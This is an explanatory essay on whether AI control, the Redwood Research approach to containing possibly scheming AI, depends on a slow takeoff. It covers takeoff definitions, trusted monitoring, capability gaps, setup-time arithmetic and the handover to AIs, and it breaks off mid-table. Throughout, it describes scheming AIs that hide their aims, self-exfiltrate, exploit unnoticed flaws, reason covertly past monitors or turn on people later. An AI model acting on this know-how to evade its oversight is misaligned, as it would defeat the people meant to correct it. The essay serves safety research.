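# Does AI control depend on ruling out a fast takeoff?

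## What are AI control and fast takeoff?

AI control is an approach to AI safety that aims to prevent catastrophe even if a capable AI system is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend, and is trying to get around their safeguards. Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The speed of takeoff matters for control because safeguards take time to build, and a quickly improving AI may be too capable for them by the time they are ready. Whether control therefore relies on slow progress depends on what "fast" means, and people have used the word in several senses.

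### Control and alignment

Alignment, the older line of work in AI safety, aims to make an AI that does not want to subvert its developers. Control assumes that alignment may have failed without anyone knowing. In episode *27* of the podcast AXRP (2024), an interview with the researchers Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, the host says roughly that an aligned AI does not want to take over the world, while a controlled one could not do so even if it tried.

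Both address the danger of scheming, in which an AI hides its aims and acts to gain power later. For example, a model might aim to copy itself out of its developer's data centre. If it tries immediately, the developer will probably notice and retrain it. If it behaves well in every test and throughout its first year of use, it may get wider permissions and a better chance to copy itself. Ordinary engineering faults are easier to deal with because a weak girder is just as weak during an inspection as at any other time.

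In Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), Greenblatt and Shlegeris treat alignment and control as two lines of defence against scheming. With alignment, the developer makes sure that its models are not scheming. With control, it makes sure that models which are scheming lack the ability to subvert the safety measures around them. A catastrophe then requires both to fail. Greenblatt and Shlegeris want developers to put at least about as much into control as into alignment, partly because they think it is much easier to check. Whatever good behaviour a developer observes, a schemer would show it too, in order to pass. Whether a model is *able* to beat a given set of safeguards is a question about capability, and a team of testers can work on it by playing the AI's part and looking for a way through. (The testers have to be at least as good at this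 as the AI, an assumption that looks safer for some AIs than for others.)

They compare the task to that of a company that takes security seriously. Such a company may vet its staff, but it doesn't rely on vetting alone, because it can't be sure that none of them is a spy. It considers the kinds of attacker it might face, works out the best plan available to each, and sets up defenses so that even that plan would probably fail. For example, a bank that prevents any clerk from opening the vault alone doesn't need to know which clerk is a thief.

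The developer has one advantage over the company. Redwood Research points out that a hacker who fails can try again from a new address, while an AI that fails and gets caught is in a much worse position than before. In AI control, catching the AI counts as a success. The aim is to prevent a scheming AI from causing a catastrophe before the developer catches it, on the assumption that a developer with proof of scheming is far more likely to shut the system down until there is a credible remedy. The plan therefore relies on a human response, which takes time.

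The company also has an advantage over the AI developer, because a spy is about as clever in his third year as on the day he was hired, while the developer keeps replacing its AI with a more capable one. The debate about takeoff is over how quickly AI will become more capable and how large each increase will be.

### Four accounts of takeoff

That debate took its familiar form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias. The field got the word FOOM from their exchange, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected that at some point one AI would undergo a fast, local increase in capability. He meant that the increase would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and that a single project would get far ahead of everyone else. The result would be a system far smarter than anything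 else around, able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He expected this to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own methods of thinking and then uses the improved methods to improve them again.

Hanson, the opponent of FOOM in the first round, rejected the local part. He did not think that one project would outstrip the world, but he thought that machine intelligence might make the world economy double in a matter of months, which most people would call fast.

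The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the clock. In *Superintelligence* (2014) a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. What interested him was how much people could do about it. A slow takeoff leaves time to adapt. In a fast one everything depends on preparations already in place, and "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives his simple formula for the pace:

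rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A takeoff can therefore be fast because a lot of effort goes in, or because improvements are easy to find.

Writers have used these labels for different lengths of time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers then at Oxford, call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days and slow if it takes years or decades. In the textbook chapter *Takeoff*, a slow takeoff takes months or years and a fast one perhaps days or even hours. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom, fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and slow in the textbook. Anyone who claims that control needs a slow takeoff should say how long a takeoff they mean.

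In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth rather than by the time between two levels of intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. At growth of 3 per cent a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would be the fastest economic boom on record, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. Doubling in one year takes growth of 100 per cent.

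Christiano expected a slow takeoff because, he argued, building a slightly worse version of something is easier than building the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the world. This means AI has a large effect *earlier* in his slow scenario than in the fast one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

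Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, checked how often the world economy has broken Christiano's pattern by doubling in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and the other between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, a period with sparse records. Fast takeoffs in this sense are rare, but two cases based on guesses about the Neolithic economy are weak evidence about AI.

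Output is also an imperfect measure of technological progress. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an AI sector that grows steadily from a tiny share of the economy and barely affects world output until it is about to dominate. The four-year doubling might never happen in that case, even though progress in the laboratory is gradual. What happens in the laboratory matters more for control than output does, because the safeguards have to work there.

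### Three things that "fast" can mean

In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett (2020) catalogued the definitions by features that include how local the change is, how long it lasts and the shape of its curve. The case for or against control depends on three variables, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

Calendar speed is how quickly new models arrive. Suppose a developer needs four months to test a new model and rebuild the safeguards around it. If models arrive once a year, the developer has eight months to spare. If they arrive once a month, the safeguards for the first model are ready on the day the fifth one arrives. The developer would be behind even if the models differed only slightly.

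Continuity describes how much capability increases from one system to the next. Suppose a developer releases models a year apart, and the longest task each can do on its own takes an hour, then two hours, then four, then a month. The developer had plenty of time before the last model, but it never had a model that could work alone for a day or a week, so it could not test safeguards meant for such a model. A large jump like this, without usable systems in between, is a discontinuity. *Takeoff* instead uses continuity to measure surprise, meaning whether earlier trends would have led one to expect the change. Surprise is also a problem, but the gap would be a problem for control even if everyone had expected it, because the intermediate systems still would not exist.

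The remaining variable is how capable the first useful AI is. "Useful" here means able to substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, for instance by greatly speeding up safety research. Redwood Research calls such AI transformatively useful. In one case, the first AI of this kind is about as good as a competent human researcher, the developer can run thousands of copies, and people can read what it writes and follow most of it. In another, no AI is much help with safety research until it is also far better than any human at hacking and persuasion. The second case doesn't require a sudden jump or fast progress. Capability could climb steadily for ten years, with AI becoming useful in this sense only at the end.

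Christiano considered a comparison with chimpanzees that would make this plausible, since they are in many ways slightly less capable than humans but do no science at all. He found the comparison weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas developers will select their weaker systems for being useful.

Calendar speed and continuity are the pair that people most often confuse, partly because it is easiest to picture a fast takeoff as a sudden jump. A takeoff can be both fast and continuous. Suppose, for illustration, that some measure of AI capability doubles in a year, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the second takes six months and the third takes three. After ten doublings, the measure has risen about a thousandfold in just under two years. The first five doublings took more than 23 months of that, and the last five took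 about three weeks. The measure passed through every value on the way up, but someone who checked it once a month would see what looked like a jump near the end.

Developers train a model, test it and deploy it, and then they train another. If more than three weeks pass between models, consecutive models will be far apart in capability even if the underlying trend is perfectly smooth. Fast progress in calendar time can therefore produce a discontinuity, unless the developer deliberately builds and studies the intermediate systems.

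### The worry about control

The worry is that safeguards built for one generation of AI may be useless against the next before anyone can react. Much of today's safety work consists of fixing problems after they are found. When people find a way to trick a language model into ignoring its rules, its developer patches the weakness in the next version. *Takeoff* uses this example to show that in a fast takeoff, the developer might have to find all such weaknesses beforehand, because the system could soon be too powerful to modify safely. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the concern to institutions in general, which by default would have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error at the pace it predicts.

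Control looks especially vulnerable to a fast takeoff. It relies on people, and on weaker AIs that the developer has reason to trust, to monitor a stronger system, and its proponents say it will not work for arbitrarily powerful AI. If capability rises quickly, the monitors may fall too far behind that system. A developer that has caught its AI scheming may also still be deciding what to do when a more capable successor is ready.

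*Does the AI control agenda broadly rely on no FOOM being possible?* is a question posted on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work. The questioner used "FOOM" to mean a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs that have taken over AI research keep improving AI software without additional hardware, faster than further improvements become harder to find. An AI might then become orders of magnitude more capable within weeks or months on the same computers. The questioner estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance of something like this if AIs come to do all AI research, and asked whether control could adapt to it.

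Much thinking about control assumes that an AI seeking more power must get more computing hardware, for example by secretly running copies of itself in the developer's own data centres. A developer can count and guard its machines. The more specific doubt behind the question was that if better software is enough, a scheming AI might grow much stronger without taking anything that anyone would notice was gone.

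One reply was that control exists to get useful work safely out of early powerful AI, and that a leading developer could still use part of its computing power for safety research even during an explosion. The questioner agreed about the computing power but did not think this removed the doubt about hardware. Another reply was that a gain in software efficiency produces a more capable AI only when somebody trains one, and a developer whose controls are working can decline to do so. If the AI tries to improve itself anyway, that will take hours, weeks or months. For at least the early part of that time it will still be too weak to beat the controls, so the developer has a chance to notice and switch it off. The same reply held that nobody should expect the controls to keep working if the developer has told the AI to improve itself.

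This is a reasonable answer if an AI secretly tries to start an intelligence explosion, provided the attempt is conspicuous enough for its developer to notice. It helps much less if the developer wants the explosion or expects a rival to start one first.

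## Which AI systems is control meant for?

Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed control only for the first AI systems that could do much to reduce the risk from later systems. They never claimed that it would contain a superintelligence, and critics read them the same way. *The Case Against AI Control Research* describes control research as concerned only with early transformatively useful AI, and argues that most of the danger lies elsewhere.

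In the AXRP interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (Filan, 2024), the two guests describe such systems as AIs that work as researchers inside an AI company, writing and running code, and that together do far more work than the human staff. A single copy might be somewhat more or less smart than a human colleague, but it would be cheap and fast, and the company would run a great many of them. Without special precautions, the AIs would outnumber the people watching them, so AI of roughly human ability could already cause a disaster.

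### The argument

Redwood Research distinguishes three levels of capability:

- **Very dangerous.** The AI could cause an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, if nobody took countermeasures.
- **Transformatively useful.** The AI could reduce the risk from later AIs as described earlier, probably by speeding up research and some other tasks by a large factor, perhaps 30.
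- **Uncontrollable.** The AI is so good at evading safeguards, or at sabotaging the tests of those safeguards, that controlling it is infeasible.

"Uncontrollable" describes an AI's capabilities. An uncontrollable AI may still be safe if it is aligned, but its developer can then rely only on that alignment.

With these levels, one can set out the argument as follows:

1. An AI that is transformatively useful will probably also be very dangerous.
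2. An AI can be transformatively useful without being uncontrollable, and developers who build ever more powerful models will probably reach the useful level first.
3. Below the uncontrollable level, a careful developer can afford safeguards that greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe, even if the AI is scheming, and can still get a lot of useful work out of it.
4. So there is probably a range of capability in which AI is useful, dangerous and controllable, and control can reduce the risk there.

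In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls much the same range a "sweet spot". AIs in this range are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to deal with misaligned AI, but cannot disempower humanity given the countermeasures people have taken. The top of the range depends on those countermeasures, so a developer with better safeguards can control a more capable AI. AIs already in the range can help build those safeguards.

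### Why useful AI would be dangerous

Greenblatt and Shlegeris judge what a useful AI must be able to do by starting from AI strategy writer Holden Karnofsky's list of helpful projects. The list includes alignment research, finding and patching security holes, detecting misaligned AIs elsewhere and helping governments enforce agreements about AI development. An AI that greatly speeds up all of this needs broad knowledge and the ability to make complicated plans, write software, reason about research, communicate well and understand its own situation. Redwood Research considers these projects about as hard as surviving outside a developer's control and quickly gaining money and influence, so an AI capable of the projects could probably also cause harm in this way.

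If this is wrong because the first useful AI is harmless, little is lost. Developers would not need control yet and could get on with the safety work.

It would be worse if AI became dangerous well before it became useful. Shlegeris told Filan that nobody should run such a system, since it would bring risk without benefit. That advice is hard to fault, but "useful" here means useful for safety research. A model that is little help with that research may still earn its developer a great deal of money, and the developer will want to run it anyway. Carlsmith raises the related worry that the skills needed for safety work may arrive much later than those needed to automate AI development. AI would then already be speeding up its own development before the sweet spot began.

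### Why useful AI might still be controllable

The argument depends most heavily on the claim that useful AI will come before uncontrollable AI. The main threat to that claim is what Redwood Research calls a qualitatively wildly superhuman skill. An AI has such a skill if a team of people with good tools and plenty of time, perhaps months, couldn't work out how or why its output has the effect it has. It also has one if the team could follow the output but could never have produced it, and the AI can produce it without conspicuous reasoning. For example, the AI might write a program that looks ordinary to every reviewer but exploits an unknown flaw in the operating system by a route none of them would have thought of.

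Control would probably fail against an AI far more capable than humans, because reviewers couldn't tell whether its work was safe and the testers who play the AI's part couldn't estimate what it could do. But the problem is confined to a few fields. Superhuman skill at Go, for example, isn't dangerous. Greenblatt and Shlegeris worry about hacking, persuasion and the manipulation of scientific results or arguments.

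They also distinguish between superhuman quality and superhuman quantity. Suppose an AI examines a million possible designs and picks the best. No human team would have found that design, but people may still be able to check it if they can understand how the AI proposed and judged the candidates. Great speed and a large number of copies are therefore more manageable than a skill that nobody can understand.

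They expect useful AI to come before AI that is wildly superhuman at nearly everything, because a weaker AI about as capable as a top human scientist would presumably be built first. Its developer could run a huge number of copies, quickly and cheaply, and that alone would be enough to transform safety research.

This closely resembles Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff. Christiano needs a slightly worse version of a powerful AI to arrive early enough to transform the economy, while Greenblatt and Shlegeris only need it to arrive before the powerful AI. Both arguments assume that a worse version exists and is useful.

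In the interview with Filan, Greenblatt extended the point to individual skills. An AI that could find and exploit unknown flaws in Linux without trial and error would most likely have developed that ability through a general understanding of code and the world. If that understanding were massively superhuman, the AI would already have been very useful at an earlier stage. However, an AI might gain one superhuman skill in a dangerous field while remaining unremarkable elsewhere, and Redwood Research lists this possibility among its main uncertainties.

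The earlier AI must also be useful in practice. A developer has to get the AI to use its abilities, and a scheming AI may hold back. Redwood Research considers an extreme case, in which no model does human-level work for its developer until it is powerful enough to be wildly superhuman in most important fields if it really tried. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think this unlikely, because a developer could train an earlier model on high-quality examples of human work and then use some reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good results. Carlsmith is less sure that developers will manage this. He counts failing to get safety work out of capable AIs as a separate way for the plan to fail, which could happen even if the sweet spot is wide.

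Even if the first useful AI has no wildly superhuman skills in a dangerous field, it might still find a way around the safeguards. Greenblatt and Shlegeris are optimistic that it won't, but admit that they can't justify this succinctly. Every technique they have considered has conditions under which the AI could beat it. They are hopeful because they have worked through many cases, and it seemed very hard for the AI to beat everything a careful developer could feasibly do at once.

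Shlegeris gave Filan a more intuitive version, in which the AIs are just like humans and the developer has a huge supply of cheap and possibly hostile human labour. This labour would be very useful but also dangerous, since humans have carried out every takeover in history. Yet it seems possible to control, because the developer can watch everything these workers read and do, reset their memories, and limit how they communicate with one another. Shlegeris added that this isn't a valid argument on its own, and it is only as good as the resemblance between the AI and a human. Redwood Research thinks there is perhaps a 30 to 40 per cent chance that a large part of the first useful AIs' ability will come from imitating human thinking, which would tend to keep their strengths and weaknesses close to ours. By that estimate, the resemblance will probably have to come from something other than imitation.

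Future models might also think differently from current ones. When Greenblatt and Shlegeris wrote in 2024, language models could do hard tasks with many steps only by reasoning in written language, which a monitor can read. A future model might do much more of this reasoning in internal states that nobody can interpret. That would make it harder for its developer to notice a plot, and for testers to be sure they had thought of every plan the AI might think of. Redwood Research guesses that control could work if some tasks required hidden reasoning equal to about three months of human thought, but not if they required a thousand years. If the first useful AI needed very long hidden reasoning, it could be uncontrollable from the start, and the order of the levels would be wrong.

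### The gap between trusted labour and the strongest AI

Even if the order is right, control eventually stops being practical. As models become more powerful, any safeguards that still worked would make them too inefficient to be worth using. Beyond some point, the developer can't reliably test whether the safeguards work. Even for early systems, if testers put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming AI below 1 per cent, Greenblatt and Shlegeris of Redwood Research would guess that the real chance was more like 5 to 20 per cent, because the tests may be faulty. They expect developers to need something else for much more powerful AI, most obviously alignment.

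Control stops working on an AI that is too far ahead of trusted labour, the humans and weaker AIs that a developer is confident are not scheming, because they can't check its work. Greenblatt and Shlegeris give no figure for how large this gap can be, and it presumably varies with the task, since some kinds of work are much easier to check than to do.

A developer can always hire more people, but it can't easily get stronger AIs that can be trusted not to scheme. Short of a fundamental breakthrough, the only way Redwood Research knew of to confidently rule out scheming was to show that a model isn't capable enough to scheme. In early 2024 Greenblatt and Shlegeris were confident that GPT-4 wasn't capable enough, and they called that confidence a central assumption. They would have been much more pessimistic about control if they had believed that every model smarter than GPT-3 was carefully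 colluding against its developer.

If a model has to be weak for its developer to trust it, then progress in AI doesn't automatically produce better trusted models. Once models are capable enough to scheme, each new one widens the gap in capability over the best trusted model, which remains the last one too weak to scheme. A developer can still improve its trusted labour by giving its staff better tools or training a trusted model specially for monitoring, and it may one day have convincing evidence that a stronger model is aligned. All of this takes work that someone has to finish before the next model arrives.

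The developer could instead use a newer AI as a monitor without that evidence, but a strong monitor that might be scheming does little to close the gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that nobody has verified that the overseeing AIs are aligned. This problem becomes more serious as developers use more AI in their own research, including for safety oversight. The document also warns that some methods for letting weaker systems oversee stronger ones might not scale to superhuman AI.

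*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a difference between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) stands for the AI capabilities at time t that have serious consequences, and C_control(t) for people's means of governing them. The gap G(t) widens when C_AI(t) grows faster than C_control(t). In practice, a developer that relies on trusted labour needs to know whether the gap has passed the largest one its safeguards can handle. Knowing whether the gap is widening isn't enough, because the safeguards may have had margin to spare, and even a constant gap may have been too large all along.

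### Where speed comes in

Greenblatt and Shlegeris make claims about the order in which AI reaches certain levels of capability, and their argument requires no minimum time between those levels. AI could become useful before it becomes uncontrollable whether the two are ten years or ten weeks apart. A fast takeoff in calendar time therefore doesn't refute their claims about order, though a very short interval would leave little time to benefit from AI that is useful and still controllable.

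The argument does depend on systems existing within the range. In a hypothetical example where capability is measured in points, models above 40 points are capable enough to scheme, models become transformatively useful at 70, and safeguards can work as long as the strongest model is no more than 40 points above the strongest trusted model.

One developer builds models 10 points apart. Its best trusted model is at 40, which lets it control models up to 80, so its models at 70 and 80 are both useful and controllable. Another developer builds models 30 points apart, at 30, 60 and 90. Its best trusted model is at 30, which lets it control models only up to 70. Its model at 60 isn't useful enough, and its model at 90 is uncontrollable. For both developers, the level at which models become useful is below the level at which they become uncontrollable, but the second developer never has a model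 between the two. Its larger steps also leave it with a weaker trusted model, which lowers the limit of what it can control.

Fast progress makes steps this large more likely. A developer can take smaller steps by building the models in between, but it then has to spend time on models weaker than the best it could make.

Fast progress also leaves less time to strengthen trusted labour. Suppose that a year's work on tools and monitors would let the first developer's safeguards handle a gap of 50 points instead of 40, so that it could control a model at 90. If that model arrives after a month, most of that work won't be done, and the safeguards will be much the same as before. The newest AI can therefore get too far ahead of the last one its developer trusts, even if every step is small.

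Finally, a useful and controllable model reduces risk only if somebody uses it for that purpose. Carlsmith notes that AIs in the sweet spot are probably also capable enough to drive rapid AI progress, if developers apply them to AI research. A model that can speed up safety research thirtyfold may speed up work on its successor nearly as much. If so, the developer is likely to reach a useful level of capability at about the time progress towards an uncontrollable level begins to accelerate.

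## How long must the period of controllable AI last?

A useful, controllable AI reduces risk only if its developer can use it for long enough. The controllable period runs from the first transformatively useful AI to the first uncontrollable one. In 2024 Redwood Research, which proposed AI control, guessed that this period might last six months or a year if developers improve AI as fast as they can, and called it "reasonably likely to be too short". Redwood also thought developers could plausibly delay building uncontrollable AI for several years, which might be enough, but they would have to choose to do so.

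### The arithmetic

Greenblatt and Shlegeris give an example of how long the work could take. Suppose a developer needs three months to set up its control scheme and other safety measures. Suppose also that the whole company, without any help from AI, would need 30 years of research to reach the point where AI makes all earlier human work obsolete. The AI speeds up this research by a factor of 30. The total time is then

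T = S + R/s

where S is the setup time, R is the research time at human pace and s is the speed-up. The research takes a year instead of 30, so T is 15 months.

A more powerful AI saves less time than its speed-up suggests. Raising the speed-up from 30 to 3,000 cuts the research to about four days, but the three months of setup remain, so the developer finishes less than five times sooner. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took. Greenblatt and Shlegeris conclude that a developer may have little reason to use an AI much more powerful than the first useful ones, since it could be much more dangerous and setup would still delay the work.

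Their post stops there, but one can also turn the formula round and ask how large a speed-up the developer needs if the controllable period has a given length W:

s = R / (W − S)

With the same three months of setup and 30 years of research, this gives:

| Length of the period | Speed-up needed to finish | Research done at a speed-up of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 30 | 30 years |
| 1 year | 40 | 22.5 years |
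| 9 months | 60 | 15 years |
| 6 months | 120 | 7.5 years |
| 3 months or less | no speed-up is enough | none |

The inputs are round numbers that Greenblatt and Shlegeris picked for illustration, so these results aren't forecasts, but they show how quickly the problem gets worse as the period shrinks. Going from a year to six months triples the speed-up needed, because setup takes half of the shorter period. At a speed-up of 30, a developer would complete three quarters of the research in a year but only a quarter in six months. On these numbers, both periods that Redwood Research mentions for full-speed development are too short.

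Some people plan for periods as short as the shortest in the table. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) includes a scenario in which a leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months to use for safety work. If that lead were all the time available, a nine-month lead would require a 60-fold speed-up, and a two-month lead would end before the developer had finished setting up.

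### Preparing in advance

The most obvious way to save time is to do the setup beforehand. If the developer finished it before the first useful AI arrived, the research would still take a year at a speed-up of 30. A one-year period would then be just long enough, and a six-month period would require a speed-up of 60 instead of 120. Preparation therefore helps most when time is short, but six months would still not be enough unless the AI were faster than Greenblatt and Shlegeris assumed.

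Preparation also saves more time than an early start on the research does. Each month of setup done in advance saves a month of the controllable period. A year of research at human pace, done in advance, saves only 12 days, because the AI would have got through it that quickly anyway. (This assumes that the AI could have done the research at all.)

Developers can easily do some of the setup early. Redwood Research looked for a strategy that needs no scientific breakthrough, so that developers could start using it right away. It recommends that they rehearse on current models by pretending that these are capable of scheming. This would take little effort because the models are too weak to carry out sneaky plans. A company could use the rehearsals to train staff, build monitoring tools and find out which parts of its organisation get in the way.

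However, the final tests need the actual model and the exact safeguards its developer plans to use. Greenblatt and Shlegeris see an advantage in being able to adapt safeguards to the model and its tasks, but developers can't do this before the model exists. They may also have to repeat part of the work whenever they replace the model. If three models arrive during the period and each needs a month of new tests, those tests will take three months in total, as long as the original setup.

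### Does research speed up so evenly?

The formula divides all 30 years of research by the same number, but AI won't speed up every part of the work equally. An AI can write code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may still take a week to run. People may also need time to understand a result before they are willing to act on it.

Even a small amount of slow work limits the overall speed-up. If 1 per cent of the research must be done at human pace, research as a whole can't speed up more than 100-fold, however fast the AI does the rest. The developer with six months needs a 120-fold speed-up, so in that case it can't finish in time. The developer with a year needs a 40-fold speed-up, which is possible only if less than 2.5 per cent of the research must be done at human pace. Greenblatt and Shlegeris can reasonably assume a 30-fold speed-up for research as a whole, but even that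 requires AI to speed up nearly everything.

The safeguards also slow the work down. Redwood Research guesses that once AI has doubled a company's speed, staying in control will take about 10 per cent of the company's resources, but says good estimates are hard to give before anyone has seriously tried to do this efficiently. A scheming AI might also do worse safety research than it could. The relevant speed-up is therefore what a developer gets from an AI that is monitored and may be holding back.

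Finally, a larger speed-up shortens the period of controllable AI if developers also use the AI to build its successors. The formula is therefore most useful when something other than the developer's own AI research determines when the period ends.

### The handover

The amount of research needed during the period depends on what the developer wants to have by the end. The goal is to hand safety work over to AIs trustworthy enough to do it without being controlled. These AIs would be able to replace human safety researchers, but they wouldn't be superintelligent. Nobody expects control to last until people have worked out how to align a superintelligence.

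Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a full handover, after which AIs do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, dealing with outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and deciding on strategy. People can still correct the AIs or shut them down, and they still decide what kind of future they want. But if the AIs were seeking power for themselves, no safeguards would reliably stop them.

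The post recommends handing over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, and probably no smarter than the best human experts. Weaker AIs are less likely to be scheming, and people can check their work more easily. They would still be fast enough, since they might run more than 30 times as fast as a human. A smarter AI that could work 500 times as fast instead of 20 would save little time, because people would already have spent at least a few months working out how to make the handover safe. The argument from Amdahl's law applies again here, with human preparation for the handover as the bottleneck instead of the setup for control.

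To meet the standard, an AI must not be scheming and must also make a real effort at tasks whose results are hard to check, such as deciding how to manage the risks from its own successors. Redwood Research suggests aiming for an outcome about as acceptable as if a group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers were doing the work. The AIs would have to stay that reliable while doing work that would take people years or decades.

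These AIs don't have to be perfect at the start, however. If they are good enough, they can improve their own judgement and make their successors more trustworthy than themselves, and those successors can do the same. People then have less to finish during the controllable period. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but is not confident about how good the first AIs have to be for it to work.

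After the handover, the AIs will need some time before other projects create dangers that they have to deal with. If the handover starts well, the post gives them a more than 90 per cent chance (with a question mark after the figure) of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. Most of the available time therefore has to go into getting the handover right.

A short period would cause the most trouble for deciding whether an AI is ready for a handover. People have to test its judgement on problems like the ones it will face, which takes taste and human labour that AIs can't easily replace until they are ready themselves. Redwood Research expects the testing to be a huge mess if people have only a few months, perhaps while AI is still improving rapidly. It would be much easier with a few years.

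If a developer runs out of time and can't get more, a rushed handover to AIs is probably the best strategy left, according to the post, despite the huge risks. If time is short enough, it might even make sense to hand over to AIs that are probably scheming, as a last resort. So there is no exact number of months that the period of controllable AI must last, but the less time a developer has, the greater the risk that the AIs it hands over to aren't fit for the job.

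### Doubts about getting there

The tests may be hard to finish even in a period of several years. Suppose the AIs will work for five months after the handover, at 50 times human speed. In a one-month trial, people could watch them do about four years' worth of human work, and the real task would be only five times as long. But people might need many months or even years to check the result. In philosophy and the more conceptual kinds of research, checking a long argument can take nearly as much work as producing it. Better tools may speed up checking, but Redwood Research isn't sure they will do so by a large factor in every field that matters.

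Such tests also assume that the AI isn't deliberately trying to pass them. Control avoids this problem because it depends only on what an AI can do, but a handover requires people to trust the AI's goals. Redwood Research thinks that most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare would come from schemers. One example in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* is an AI that plans to carry out six-month tasks safely and then turn against people once it has the job of creating its successor. The reply is that people might be able to detect such a thought, and that detecting or preventing this kind of reasoning is the main problem to solve. If so, a developer can't reach the handover through control alone and must also make progress on alignment before the period of controllable AI ends.

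A handover may also require an AI that can learn from limited experience as efficiently as the best human experts, because some problems in safety work come with very little data. But an AI that learns this well could also train on far more experience than any person gets in a lifetime, and it might quickly become superhuman at a great many things. Redwood Research guesses that a handover doesn't require such efficient learning, but it isn't confident and has no particular solution if the guess is wrong. In that case, AIs might become uncontrollable before any of them were fit for a handover, and a longer period of controllable AI wouldn't be enough by itself.

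One critic of control has argued that people without help from AI aren't remotely on track to align a superintelligence within ten years. For them to succeed in that time, AIs will probably have to come up with new research agendas themselves. People can supervise an AI fairly well on a narrow task like running experiments for a human team, but its choice of research questions is much harder to supervise, because a bad agenda may look promising for a long time, whether the AI proposed it by mistake or on purpose.

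Proponents of control answered that the first handover doesn't require anyone to align a superintelligence. The AIs only have to be trustworthy, wise and good at open-ended work, and people could make this considerably more likely by pursuing existing lines of research, though building such AIs might still take some new ideas. The critic agreed that this more modest goal makes things much better, but replied that each existing line still involves a good deal of agenda-setting, and that the lines most likely to justify switching off the controls seemed to have the most unanswered questions. An extreme example is building working copies of human minds, which people might have good reason to trust but nobody knows how to make.

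The modest goal makes the task smaller and is the right one for judging how long control must last. But the 30 years of research in the example was only an assumption, and the total depends heavily on it. With the same setup time and a speed-up of 30, ten years of research would take seven months in all, and a hundred years would take 43 months. If the research depends on ideas nobody has had yet, people can't say which figure is closer, and they may not find out until the period of controllable AI has begun.

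## How much time would a fast takeoff leave?

How long AI stays controllable depends mostly on how quickly it improves once AIs do the research. Proponents of control plan for rapid improvement. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shlegeris said he mostly thinks about the middle of an intelligence explosion, when AIs can do almost all the work that an AI company's human researchers used to do. He imagined a company in 2028 with perhaps 1,000 research staff and 100,000 copies of its newest AI, each working about 15 times as fast as a person. That is 100 copies per staff member, which together would do about 1,500 hours of human work every hour.

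He also expects the staff to be in a hurry. In his account, people who worried about AI used to imagine strictly regulated companies that would stop if things looked dangerous. In that world, it would be better not to rely on control at all. They have since lowered their expectations, which makes control look more useful. So its proponents are not assuming a slow takeoff. But "intelligence explosion" covers a wide range of speeds, and a plan that works at one speed may fail at another.

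*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. The classic loop runs through software alone, so it can proceed without new chip factories. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence uses this loop to separate two views of takeoff. On the fast view, software is enough to take AI from automating its own research to far beyond human ability within months. On the slow view, the loop starts only once AI has also automated the physical side of its own production, and the world becomes unrecognisable over years.

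The same post notes that on the fast view, physical technology barely improves during the software explosion. People outside the company might therefore see little change until the explosion was nearly over.

### The standard model

As AIs improve AI software, they get better at research, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. The usual model measures software by its efficiency, meaning how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of capability. In this model, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

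If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. In general it takes 2^(1/r) times as much. But if AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many of them, so the research goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

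Suppose the first doubling takes three months. The table gives the length, in months, of each of the first four doublings, which together make the software 16 times as efficient.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | about 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
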